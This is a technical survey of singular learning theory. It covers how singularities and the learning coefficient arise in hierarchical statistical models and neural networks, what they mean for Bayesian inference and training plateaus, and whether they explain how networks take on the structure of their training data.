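# Singularities in hierarchical statistical models, and whether they explain why neural networks take on the structure of their training data

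## Hierarchical models, singularities and effective dimension

A hierarchical statistical model has layers or hidden variables, so that it contains simpler models as special cases. A neural network is one, because setting some of its weights to zero leaves a smaller network. Mixtures of bell curves and the tree models that biologists use to reconstruct evolution are others. In all of these models, many parameter settings can describe exactly the same probability distribution, which textbook statistics excludes by assumption. Near such settings, the number of parameters overstates the model's complexity, sometimes by a great deal.

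Singular learning theory is the branch of mathematical statistics that deals with these models. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, founded it around 2000, and for two decades he and his collaborators did most of the work on it. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, serves as an effective dimension in place of the number of parameters. More recently, researchers interested in AI safety have used the theory to try to explain why trained neural networks often seem to contain structure that resembles the process behind their training data. There is no settled explanation yet. Perhaps the network's degeneracies, meaning the ways in which its parameters can change with little or no effect on its performance, reflect the structure of the data and bias learning towards solutions that share it.

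### A model and its fibre

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w. The parameter is usually a list of d numbers; for a neural network it is the list of all the weights. The data come from some true distribution q(x), and learning is the search for a w that brings p(x|w) close to q(x). The customary measure of the remaining gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

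K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ] dx,

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. When engineers train a network to predict, they usually minimise the negative log-likelihood of the data. Averaged over an unlimited supply of data, that loss differs from K only by a constant, so the two have the same minima and the same shape around them.

The fibre of q is the set of parameter settings w that give exactly the true distribution, meaning K(w) = 0. If no setting does, the fibre is replaced by the set of settings with the lowest K. How K behaves near the fibre depends first on the Fisher information matrix, a d × d table of how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in each parameter and each pair of parameters. If the matrix is not invertible, a small step in some direction leaves the distribution unchanged to first order.

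*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is everywhere positive definite, and therefore invertible. All other models are singular. A bell curve with an unknown mean, for example, is regular. According to Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, almost every model that extracts hidden structure is singular.

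Suppose that marks in mathematics and physics correlate only because both depend on an unobserved ability, and that all three variables are scaled to mean zero and variance one. Let a be the correlation between ability and the mathematics mark, and b the correlation between ability and the physics mark. The two marks then have correlation ab. The model has two parameters, each between −1 and 1, but only their product has an observable effect. With the variances fixed, this is the smallest interesting case of the models that Drton, Lin and colleagues analysed in *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (2014).

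If the marks are truly uncorrelated, the fibre is the set where ab = 0, which is a cross made of the lines a = 0 and b = 0. Near any point except the centre, the fibre looks like an ordinary line. At the centre, where a = b = 0, the two lines meet and the fibre is not smooth, so this point is a singularity.

If the true correlation is instead 0.5, the fibre is the curve ab = 0.5, which has one arc where both parameters are positive and a mirror image where both are negative. The arcs don't cross, and the fibre has no singularity. The model is still singular, because a whole curve of parameters gives the same distribution. Its Fisher matrix is a multiple of the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), whose determinant is zero for all a and b. So a model can be singular even when the fibre of the true distribution has no singularity.

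### Effective dimension as a rate of shrinking

How much simpler does the cross make the model than a single isolated solution would? The theory's answer comes from asking how much of parameter space is nearly right. Fix a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and Watanabe proved that it does so according to the law

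V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and it governs a much weaker logarithmic correction. A low λ means that near-perfect parameters remain plentiful even at strict tolerances. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, describes λ as a kind of volume dimension. One can also read it as a quantity of information: for Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, it is the number of bits needed, close to the truth, to specify a parameter with half the remaining error.

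In a regular model K is nearly quadratic around its single minimum. The set K < ε is then an ellipsoid whose width in each of d directions is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1. (Drton and colleagues define λ as twice this quantity, and their figures need halving before one compares them with other people's.)

The first example is the regular case with two parameters, K = a² + b². The set K < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

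Then take K = a²b². Up to a constant factor, which has no effect on λ or m, this is how the divergence behaves near the fibre when the two exam marks are uncorrelated. It is enough to look at the quarter of the parameter square where a and b lie between 0 and 1, since the other quarters are mirror images. The condition K < ε now reads ab < √ε. For a below √ε every value of b qualifies, which contributes a strip of area √ε. For larger a, b must stay below √ε/a, and integrating that from √ε to 1 contributes √ε · log(1/√ε). Altogether

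V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The difference from the regular case is large. At a tolerance of 0.0001, about 5.6% of the quarter square is good enough, against 0.008% when K = a² + b². Drton and colleagues reach the same exponent by another route. They integrate exp(−n a²b²) over the unit square, the kind of integral that decides how probable a Bayesian finds a model after n observations, and it falls off as log n/√n.

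Counting flat directions cannot replace the integration, because it gives the wrong λ at the centre of the cross. K stays at zero there if only a changes or only b changes, so both parameters count as flat. The formula for regular models would then give λ = 0, as if the volume did not shrink at all. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of K, gives the same wrong answer because all its entries are zero at that point. Both methods miss that K rises when a and b change together. A step of size t in each raises K to t⁴.

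A more careful count subtracts the dimension of the fibre from the number of parameters. The cross is one-dimensional, so one of the two parameters remains, which gives the correct λ of 1/2. That agreement is a coincidence, and the count omits the logarithm. The table compares this count with the true values for five loss functions. In the second row, r is a nonzero correlation.

| K near the fibre | Fibre | Half of (parameters minus fibre dimension) | λ | m |
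|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (ab − r)² | a smooth curve | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| a²b² + a²c² + b²c² | three lines through a point | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The fourth function is an example from Lau and colleagues. The last comes from the exam model with a third mark, when all three marks are uncorrelated with one another. Here c is the third mark's correlation with ability. For both functions, the dimension of the fibre gives too high a figure.

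Watanabe's general method is to change coordinates until K becomes a product of powers. A 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that this is possible. Suppose that in the new coordinates K is a product of terms u_j^(2k_j), and that the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a product of terms u_j^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum at the same point. The function a²b² already has this form, and both of its ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

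For the three exam marks, one can substitute a = u, b = uv and c = uz. Then K = u⁴(v² + z² + v²z²), and the substitution multiplies volumes by u², so the ratio for u is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The remaining factor behaves like v² + z² and contributes a ratio of 1, so the minimum is 3/4.

Volume in this theory is weighted by a prior, the probability distribution assigned to parameters before seeing data. The choice of prior seldom affects λ, as long as the prior is positive and finite on the fibre. The one well-known exception is Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice among statisticians, which vanishes exactly at the singularities. Watanabe notes that λ is never below d/2 under this prior. The low effective dimension of a singular model therefore depends on using an ordinary prior as well as on the model itself.

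The coefficient λ describes a whole model at a given true distribution, but a trained network is a single point in parameter space, and often one that does not fit the data perfectly. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient (LLC). They take a minimum w* of the loss, draw a small ball around it, and apply the volume law only to parameters inside the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. In the model with three marks, the LLC is 3/4 at the centre, where the lines meet, and 1 at other points on the lines. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC on the fibre.

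The mathematician Daniel Murfet gave Filan a simpler example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Suppose a loss has ten parameters and several minima at different heights. Near the lowest minimum the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, and near a somewhat higher one it looks like a sum of eight, so their LLCs are 5 and 4. The higher minimum fits worse but is more degenerate, and Bayesian inference trades off fit against degeneracy.

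Unlike measures of flatness based on the Hessian, the LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so it is a better candidate for an intrinsic property of a solution. However, its theory relies on a technical condition about how the log-likelihood varies near the minimum. This condition holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether one can assume it for real data. Estimating the LLC of an actual network is also difficult.

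### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

In the literature on singularities, "hierarchical" describes the model. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, use it for systems that reduce to a smaller version of themselves when a component vanishes or duplicates another. Their first example is a network with one hidden unit and output v·tanh(wx). If either v or w is zero, the output is zero whatever the value of the other, so the parameters that give zero output form the cross vw = 0, the same figure as for the uncorrelated exam marks. Their second example is a mixture of two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ in proportions v and 1 − v. It reduces to a single bell curve when v is 0 or 1, in which case one of the means has no effect, and also when the means coincide, in which case v has no effect.

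In other work, "hierarchical" describes the data. Living things divide into animals and plants, animals divide into birds and fish, and the features of a species reflect what happened at each branching. Similarly, a sentence contains clauses, which contain phrases, which contain words. This kind of hierarchy is a tree of causes in the process that generates the data, and it exists whether or not anyone fits a model.

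Latent tree models, such as the one for exam marks, are hierarchical in both senses if the data really come from such a tree. This makes them convenient for proving theorems but slightly misleading as a guide to other models, because the two properties are independent in general. Suppose a statistician ignores the hidden ability and fits the correlation between the two marks directly, as one free number r. The data still come from a hidden cause, but the model is regular, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 whether or not the marks correlate. Conversely, a large network fitted to pure noise has many singularities, although its data contain no hierarchy that could explain them. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, contains smaller transformers, but nothing in its design is shaped like a grammar.

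The degeneracy therefore depends on both the model and the data. According to a lecture by Pepin Lehalleur (2024), the singularities of K, a function "associated to the model and the data-generating process", control the model's performance.

### The claim in three parts

The idea that singularities explain how networks come to resemble the source of their data combines claims that are worth separating, because some are much better established than others.

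1. The singularities of a hierarchical model lie where its hierarchy collapses to a simpler one.
2. The effective dimension at a solution depends on which part of the hierarchy a good fit to the data requires.
3. This dependence is the reason why trained networks take on the structure of the process that generated their data.

The statement about collapse is geometric, and one can prove or refute it for a given family of models. It holds for the two exam marks, where every point on the cross represents the simpler model in which the marks are independent, and the singularity is the point where both links to the hidden variable are zero. It does not hold for every kind of degeneracy. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing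 the output. This freedom exists nearly everywhere in parameter space and has nothing to do with smaller networks. Murfet calls such symmetries boring and is interested in the degeneracies that differ from one region to another.

*Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) proves that, in fully connected networks whose activation function is a generic polynomial of high degree, almost every function the network can compute comes from only finitely many parameter settings. But when some neurons contribute nothing to the output, the weights leading into them no longer affect the function, so the set of parameter settings that produce it (its fibre) has at least one dimension for each of those weights. The paper also proves, under some conditions on the architecture, that the smaller subnetworks left without these neurons are singular points.

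The authors warn against reading too much into that last result. Their singular points lie in the space of functions, where each function appears only once, whereas singular learning theory concerns degeneracy in the space of parameters. Neither implies the other. In the convolutional networks they study, almost every function comes from exactly one parameter setting, yet subnetworks still produce singular points in the space of functions.

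Effective dimension connects the geometry to the data. The model with two exam marks shows this only weakly, since λ is 1/2 whether or not the marks correlate and only the multiplicity changes, from 1 to 2. With a third mark, λ itself changes. Setting the variances aside, the results of Drton and colleagues give λ = 3/2 when all three marks correlate, 1 when only two of them do, and 3/4 when none do. The model has the same three parameters in each case, but λ falls as fewer links to the hidden variable are needed. Wang and Murfet make the corresponding general point for neural networks, that a change in the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum. Whether that change follows the hierarchy in the data as closely as it does in the three-mark model is an empirical question.

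Much less is certain about trained networks. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain from structure in the data to the geometry of the loss, then to the course of training, and finally to structure inside the network. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) states the geometric part cautiously, saying that the landscape of a singular model "often reflects" information about both its internal structure and its training data.

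Murfet argues for the first link in the chain by treating the loss as a set of constraints on the parameters. A sum such as a² + b² is zero only if a = 0 and b = 0, while a product such as a²b² is zero if a = 0 or b = 0. A complicated loss combines many conditions of both kinds. These conditions come from regularities in the data, and how they combine determines the shape of the low-loss region. This explanation of why data affect the geometry is persuasive and, as Murfet says, close to a tautology. It leaves open whether those regularities can be recovered from the geometry, or whether the geometry resembles the tree of causes behind the data.

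The forum post *A simple sketch of the role data structure plays in loss landscape* tries to be more specific about symmetry. Suppose that transforming the inputs, for instance by rotating them, leaves the true distribution unchanged, and that the model can imitate the transformation by changing its parameters. Then the changed parameters must fit the data as well as the old ones, so a symmetry of the data produces a degeneracy of the model. The post works this out for exponential models with a fixed list of features, but this example doesn't show that the data's symmetry causes degeneracy. If no feature is redundant, each distribution in the model corresponds to exactly one setting of the parameters, so the "changed" parameters are the same as the old ones and there is no degeneracy. If some feature is redundant, the model is degenerate whatever the data. The post also suggests a more realistic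 model in which the features are learned, which avoids this objection, but it doesn't work that case out.

The larger gap is between Bayesian inference and training. The theorems of singular learning theory describe the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data, and how it changes as the amount of data grows. Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters to reduce the error on small batches of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that this process may not find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between Bayesian inference and training a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

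Current work partly avoids the problem. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of a point on the training path as a small Bayesian model, so researchers can measure the geometry around a network without first showing that a Bayesian would have chosen that network. With this approach, finding that the LLC near a trained network varies with the hierarchy in its data would be good evidence about effective dimension, but the network might have acquired its structure for an unrelated reason and the geometry might only reflect the result. To support the claim that the geometry causes the structure, researchers would have to use the geometry to predict which of several solutions training will reach, and then change the data to alter the outcome. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists topics on which AI safety needs mathematicians, including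 the underlying question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

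## 1990s to 2003: hierarchical learning machines are shown to be singular

In 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui, working in Japan, tried to choose the number of hidden units in a neural network using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. AIC estimates a model's error on new data by taking its error on the training data and adding a penalty for each parameter. It worked poorly, as others had reported for years, but according to Amari and colleagues, Hagiwara's group was the first to trace the problem to the singular structure of the network.

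The penalty per parameter comes from classical estimation theory. In a regular model, the parameters that best fit n observations follow a bell curve around the true ones, with covariance equal to the inverse of the Fisher matrix divided by n. AIC, BIC and MDL all depend on that bell curve, and the latter two add a penalty of (log n)/2 per parameter. If a network has more hidden units than are needed to represent the true distribution, the Fisher matrix has no inverse at the true parameters, and the best-fitting parameters do not approach a bell curve however much data there is.

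In a regular model with k parameters, twice the log-likelihood gain of the fitted model over the true distribution averages k for any large sample size n. In a singular model, the gain can grow without limit as n increases. Hartigan suggested in 1985 that it grows like log log n for mixtures of normal distributions, and Fukumizu showed in 2003 that it grows like log n for multilayer networks under certain conditions. In these networks, the true distribution does not determine the input weights of a redundant hidden unit, so the fitting procedure can choose the weights that best match the noise. Hotelling and Weyl had noticed odd behaviour in mixtures in 1939, but statisticians mostly set such models aside as pathological. Amari and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because nearly all the hierarchical models that engineers use are singular.

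### How a small network sits inside a larger one

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, worked out the geometry for networks with one layer of H hidden units and a single output,

f(x) = v₀ + v₁ tanh(w₁·x) + … + v_H tanh(w_H·x).

Here x is the list of L inputs with a constant 1 added, so that each w_j includes a bias, and v_j is the output weight of unit j. H units can compute any function that H − 1 units can. But there is no unique way to embed the smaller network's parameter space in the larger one's, because a smaller network can be written as a larger one in many ways.

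Sussmann had proved in 1992 that these ways are essentially of three kinds. A hidden unit may have output weight zero, so that it has no effect on the network's output. Its input weights may all be zero apart from the bias, so that it outputs a constant, which v₀ could supply instead. Or two units may have the same input weights (or exactly opposite ones), in which case one unit could replace both. Fukumizu had shown in 1996 that the Fisher matrix is singular at exactly the parameters where at least one of these conditions holds.

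Gradient descent comes to rest at critical points, where all derivatives of the error are zero. Suppose that a network with H − 1 units has reached such a point, for instance its best possible fit. To see what becomes of it in the larger network, let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. It measures the error that remains on that example. The derivatives of the total error E are

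∂E/∂v_j = Σᵢ gᵢ tanh(w_j·xᵢ) and ∂E/∂w_j = v_j Σᵢ gᵢ tanh′(w_j·xᵢ) xᵢ.

A unit with input weights u and output weight v can be split into two copies with the same input weights u and with output weights sv and (1 − s)v. This leaves the output and all the gᵢ unchanged. Each derivative in the larger network then equals a derivative in the smaller one or a multiple of it, and at a critical point the smaller network's derivatives are all zero. This holds for every real s, so one critical point of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) splits a unit into three or more copies, which turns the line into a plane or a flat set of higher dimension.

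If a unit's output weight is zero, its input weights and bias can take any values without affecting the function, so the equivalent parameters fill a flat space of L + 1 dimensions. Most of them are not critical points, because the derivative with respect to the new unit's output weight is the correlation between the unit's activity and the remaining error, which is usually nonzero. This correlation is guaranteed to be zero only when the input weights are zero, leaving just the bias. The unit's output is then constant, and adding a constant doesn't help because v₀ already has its best value. The critical points again form a line, but within a much larger space of equivalent parameters. Fukumizu and Amari prove that every point on this line is a saddle, meaning that the error falls in some directions and rises in others.

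All of this holds for any data and any loss function, and depends little on the activation function. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) and *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) extend the construction from shallow networks to deep ones.

### Why training stalls

Training can get stuck on the line of duplicated units. Before 1999, no one had rigorously proved that networks of this kind have local minima. Two groups proved that a small network learning the XOR function has none at finite weights, although researchers had long believed that it did.

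Starting from a point on the line, move the input weights of the two copies apart in opposite directions, and balance the two moves so that the output does not change to first order. If δ is the direction of separation, the error changes by an amount proportional to

s(1 − s) · δᵀAδ, where A = v Σᵢ gᵢ tanh″(u·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Suppose that the smaller network is at a strict minimum and that δᵀAδ is positive for every nonzero δ. Then for s between 0 and 1, the error rises whichever way the copies separate, so every point on that segment of the line is a local minimum. Beyond either end of the segment, s(1 − s) is negative and the points are saddles. If δᵀAδ is negative for every nonzero δ, the minima lie outside the segment instead. If its sign depends on δ, the whole line consists of saddles. The network computes the same function all along the line, but training can get stuck on one part of it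 and still reduce the error from the rest.

Fukumizu and Amari used this to explain the plateau, a long stretch of training in which the error barely falls and then suddenly drops. If the network learns from one example at a time, its parameters are drawn to the segment of minima and move randomly along it until they pass one end and escape. In one simulation, a network with two inputs and three hidden units started close to such a minimum. Its error stayed on a plateau for about 50,000 passes through the data and then fell steeply.

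This simulation shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it is common. In the same experiment, A often had eigenvalues of both signs, which meant there was no trap, so the authors had to look for training sets that produced one. They also show that when the network has several outputs, every point on the line is a saddle. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) reports that giving the neurons biases drastically reduces the number of stable stretches, and cites an argument by Petzka and Sminchisescu that the conditions for a trap in a deep network are extremely unlikely to hold in practice.

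Saddles can slow training without trapping it. Amari and colleagues illustrate this with data points scattered in three-dimensional space around an unknown centre that is known to lie on a cone. Two parameters describe the centre, its distance ξ from the tip and its direction θ around the axis. At the tip, every θ gives the same point, so the tip is a singularity. In one run the true centre was at ξ = 1 and θ = 0, while the estimate started at ξ = 1.5 on nearly the opposite side. A wrong direction increases the error less near the tip, so the estimate first moved towards it. The estimate then had to turn, but the gradient with respect to θ is proportional to ξ, so turning is slowest near the tip. The error curve had a clear plateau, even though the true centre was not near the singularity.

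Amari's remedy, the natural gradient, multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. On the cone, the speed of turning then becomes proportional to 1/ξ, and the plateau disappears. Rattray and Saad, in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, found that the method shortens or removes plateaus in multilayer networks with many inputs. These results are good evidence that singular geometry causes these delays. Fukumizu and Amari left open whether it causes all plateaus, and *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) still describes the general causes as unclear.

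### Watanabe's theorem

Gradient descent spends a long time near smaller networks because it moves slowly there. Bayesian inference favours them because of the prior. Amari and colleagues point out that a prior that is smooth over the parameters is far from smooth over the functions they compute. A function that infinitely many parameter settings produce gets an infinitely larger density than one that only a few settings produce. Watanabe worked out how large this effect is once there are data.

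The quantity to calculate is the free energy, F = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior. In 1999 Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, proved what amounts to the formula

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where L is the loss per observation of the true distribution and O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. His original version concerns the average of F over all possible training sets. It assumes that some parameter gives the true distribution exactly, that the prior is smooth and confined to a bounded region, and that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters, with power series that converge within a radius bounded away from zero. Networks of tanh units can satisfy these conditions. The ReLU function is not analytic, so the theorem as it stands does not cover ReLU networks.

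The proof begins by removing the randomness of the data. Once nL has been subtracted, the average free energy is at most −log Z(n), where

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

and K is the divergence from the truth. For a bound in the other direction, Watanabe showed that chance fluctuations in the data are small wherever K is small. At worst they have the effect of replacing n by n/2 and adding a constant. Halving n changes λ log n only by a constant, so it is enough to find out how Z(n) shrinks.

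Z(n) depends only on how much prior probability lies at each value of K. Let v(t) be the density of that probability at K = t, which is the derivative of the volume V(t) from the previous section. Then Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt, and for large n only the behaviour of v near t = 0 matters.

To find that behaviour, Watanabe used a zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

For positive z the integral is finite. For negative z the integrand grows without bound near the fibre, and the more volume there is near the fibre, the sooner the integral diverges as z decreases. The function ζ extends analytically to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, all at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is at −λ and has order m. A term 1/(z + λ)^m in ζ corresponds to a term proportional to t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) in v, which contributes a term proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)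 to Z. Taking −log Z gives the formula.

It remains to locate the poles. In the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem supplies, with the exponents k_j and h_j introduced earlier, the zeta function breaks up into integrals over one variable at a time,

∫₀¹ u^(2kz + h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1),

each of which has its pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). This is where the rule that λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) comes from.

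Take K = a²b⁴, with a and b spread evenly between 0 and 1. Up to a constant factor, this is the divergence of a model that predicts ab²x when the correct prediction is always zero. K is already a product of powers, so no change of coordinates is necessary:

ζ(z) = ∫∫ a^(2z) b^(4z) da db = 1/[(2z + 1)(4z + 1)] = ½/(z + ¼) − ½/(z + ½).

The poles are at −1/4 and −1/2, and both are simple. Reading off the corresponding terms gives

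v(t) = ½ t^(−3/4) − ½ t^(−1/2), and hence Z(n) ≈ 1.81 n^(−1/4) − 0.89 n^(−1/2).

For large n the second term is negligible and −log Z(n) ≈ ¼ log n − 0.59, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. With 10,000 observations, −log Z is about 1.8. For the regular case K = a² + b² on the same square, it is about 9.5, so if both models fit equally well, a Bayesian finds the singular one about 2,200 times as probable. If K is a²b² instead, the two poles coincide at −1/2, so m = 2 and the log log n term appears.

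Watanabe's own example was a small network with two hidden units and no biases, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), when the true output is zero. Expanding tanh in powers of x shows that the output vanishes if ab + cd = 0 and ab³ + cd³ = 0. A little algebra shows that there are two ways to meet both conditions. Either each unit contributes nothing by itself (ab = 0 and cd = 0), or the units coincide up to sign and cancel each other. These are the same silent and duplicated units that Fukumizu and Amari had studied, and all the sets they form meet at the origin. There Watanabe changed coordinates to

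a = x, b = y³w − yzw, c = xzw, d = y,

where x now stands for a coordinate, not the input. K becomes x²y⁶w² times a positive factor, and volumes are multiplied by xy³w. The ratios are 1 for x, 4/6 for y and 1 for w, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2.

### What the coefficient bounds and predicts

Watanabe also proved that λ is at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters, as long as the prior is positive on the fibre. Near any point of the fibre, K grows at most like the square of the distance. The parameters with K < ε therefore include a ball whose volume shrinks like ε^(d/2), and any additional volume cannot raise λ.

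A sharper bound shows how λ depends on the part of the network that the truth needs. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (2000), considered a network with L inputs, M outputs and H hidden units, when H₀ of the units would be enough to produce the truth. He found that

λ ≤ ½ [ H₀(L + M + 1) + (H − H₀) · min(L + 1, M) ].

In a network with L inputs and M outputs, each hidden unit has L + M + 1 parameters. A unit needed to represent the true function can add as much as half that number to λ, but a surplus unit adds at most half the smaller of L + 1 and M. A network with ten inputs, one output and twenty hidden units has 240 parameters. A regular model with that many parameters would have λ = 120, but if five hidden units are enough to represent the true function, the network's λ is at most 37.5.

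The same paper also covers the case where no setting of the network reproduces the truth. For each number k of hidden units in use, a misfit term proportional to n is added to a complexity term proportional to log n. The free energy is at most the smallest of these sums, up to a constant. The k that gives the smallest sum is small when there are few data and rises as data accumulate. In the network with ten inputs and one output, each extra unit in use adds 5.5 log n to the complexity term. If the unit lowers the loss by 0.01 per observation, the reduction in misfit outweighs the added complexity after about 4,600 observations. That figure treats an upper bound as exact, so it only illustrates the trade-off. But the paper already contains the idea that one large model can behave like a series of growing ones, with no change to its architecture.

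The learning coefficient also determines how fast the error of Bayesian prediction shrinks. A Bayesian predicts by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior, and the expected divergence of that prediction from the truth equals the increase in average free energy from one more observation, minus L. Differencing the formula for F suggests an error of about λ/n. In 1999 Watanabe had to assume that the error has a regular expansion in n, because a formula for F with a bounded remainder does not determine the differences between successive values of F. *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) gives a theorem, without that assumption, that n times the expected error tends to λ if extreme values of the log-likelihood ratio are rare enough. The truth must still lie within the model or, as Watanabe allows in his 2022 review, satisfy the technical condition on the log-likelihood that the theory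 of the LLC also relies on.

The gain comes from Bayesian averaging and may not carry over to a single best-fitting parameter. *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2001) compares the two on a higher-dimensional cone whose direction takes k numbers to describe, with the true distribution at the tip. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian error is 1/(2n) for any k, while the error of the best-fitting parameter grows in proportion to k. For a cone that opens at 45 degrees with k = 100, the latter is about 25/n, fifty times the Bayesian error. Ordinary neural network training also ends with a single parameter setting, so a low λ does not by itself explain why trained networks predict well.

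### A truth near a singularity

One objection is that no real process is exactly a network with five hidden units, so the true distribution never lies exactly at a singularity. If the classical theory holds everywhere else, singularities might matter little in practice.

Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (2002), studied a model simple enough to analyse completely. Its prediction is a·(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)), where the e_j are fixed functions and a and the b_j are parameters. The singularities are the points where the model predicts zero because a = 0 or all the b_j are zero. The model's regular counterpart fits the N products ab_j directly as free coefficients and has an expected error of N/(2n).

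They placed the truth at a divergence of c/n from the zero prediction. If the divergence were fixed, enough data would make the difference obvious and the singularity would lose its influence. If it shrank faster than 1/n, the difference would be undetectable even with large n. At c/n, the difference stays near the limit of what n observations can detect. Let r be the size of the true signal on this scale, so that c = r²/2.

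When r = 0 the truth is on the singularity and the Bayesian error is 1/(2n), as on the cone. As r grows, the error approaches the regular value N/(2n), but the route depends on N. For N = 2 the singular model does worse than the regular one once r exceeds 2.8. For N = 3 it does worse only between 3.8 and 6.8. For N of 4 or more it does better at every distance. When r is large, n times the error is approximately

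N/2 − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(2r²).

(Watanabe and Amari define their coefficient as twice this.) With N = 10 and r = 10, the error is still about 6% below that of the regular model. So when data are limited, a singularity affects Bayesian learning well beyond the singular point, and it helps in all but the smallest of these models.

This answers only part of the objection. The region of influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a fixed true distribution away from the singularity eventually falls outside it. The model is far simpler than a deep network, with one product of parameters and a prior that treats all directions of b alike. Watanabe and Amari also found that two uses of the theory can conflict, because the model with the lower free energy can be the one that predicts worse. If free energy is used to choose between this model and a simpler one that always predicts zero, then at any fixed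 c it favors the simpler one once there is enough data. The larger model's extra complexity adds about ½ log n to its free energy, while its improvement in fit does not grow with n.

Singularities also affect training by gradient descent when the parameters are not exactly at one. *Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines* (2005) found that plateaus are most serious when the best solution lies close to a singularity.

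### Whose hierarchy it is

By 2003 the claim that singularities lie where a model reduces to a simpler one had a solid mathematical basis, at least for networks with one layer of tanh units. According to Watanabe's bound, λ depends on how much simpler the model could be and still represent the true distribution.

But the ladder is a property of the model and does not depend on the training data. Watanabe's bound depends on the structure of the data only through H₀, the number of units needed to represent the true function. If two target functions each require five units, the bound is the same for both, even if one comes from a tree of causes and the other is arbitrary. Their actual learning coefficients might differ, but nobody had yet asked whether such a difference would reflect the tree. To study that question, researchers needed models in which they could compute λ from the shape of a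 tree, and networks whose successive plateaus they could compare with the levels of a hierarchy in the data.

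## 2005 to 2025: the learning coefficient is computed from the shape of a latent tree

Suppose that several yes-or-no symptoms depend on one hidden disease and are otherwise unrelated. This is a naive Bayes model, the simplest tree of causes, with one hidden node and an edge from it to each observed variable. With s symptoms it has 2s + 1 parameters: the frequency of the disease and, for each symptom, its probability in sick and in healthy people. *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks* (Rusakov and Geiger, 2005) used Watanabe's method to calculate λ for every distribution the model can represent, as long as each combination of symptoms has a positive probability.

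With three or more symptoms, λ takes one of three values. If at least three symptoms depend on the disease, λ is (2s + 1)/2, half the number of parameters. If exactly two do, it is (2s − 1)/2, and if all the symptoms are independent of one another, it is (s + 1)/2. With ten symptoms these values are 10.5, 9.5 and 5.5. The strength of a symptom's dependence on the disease doesn't affect λ, as long as it isn't zero.

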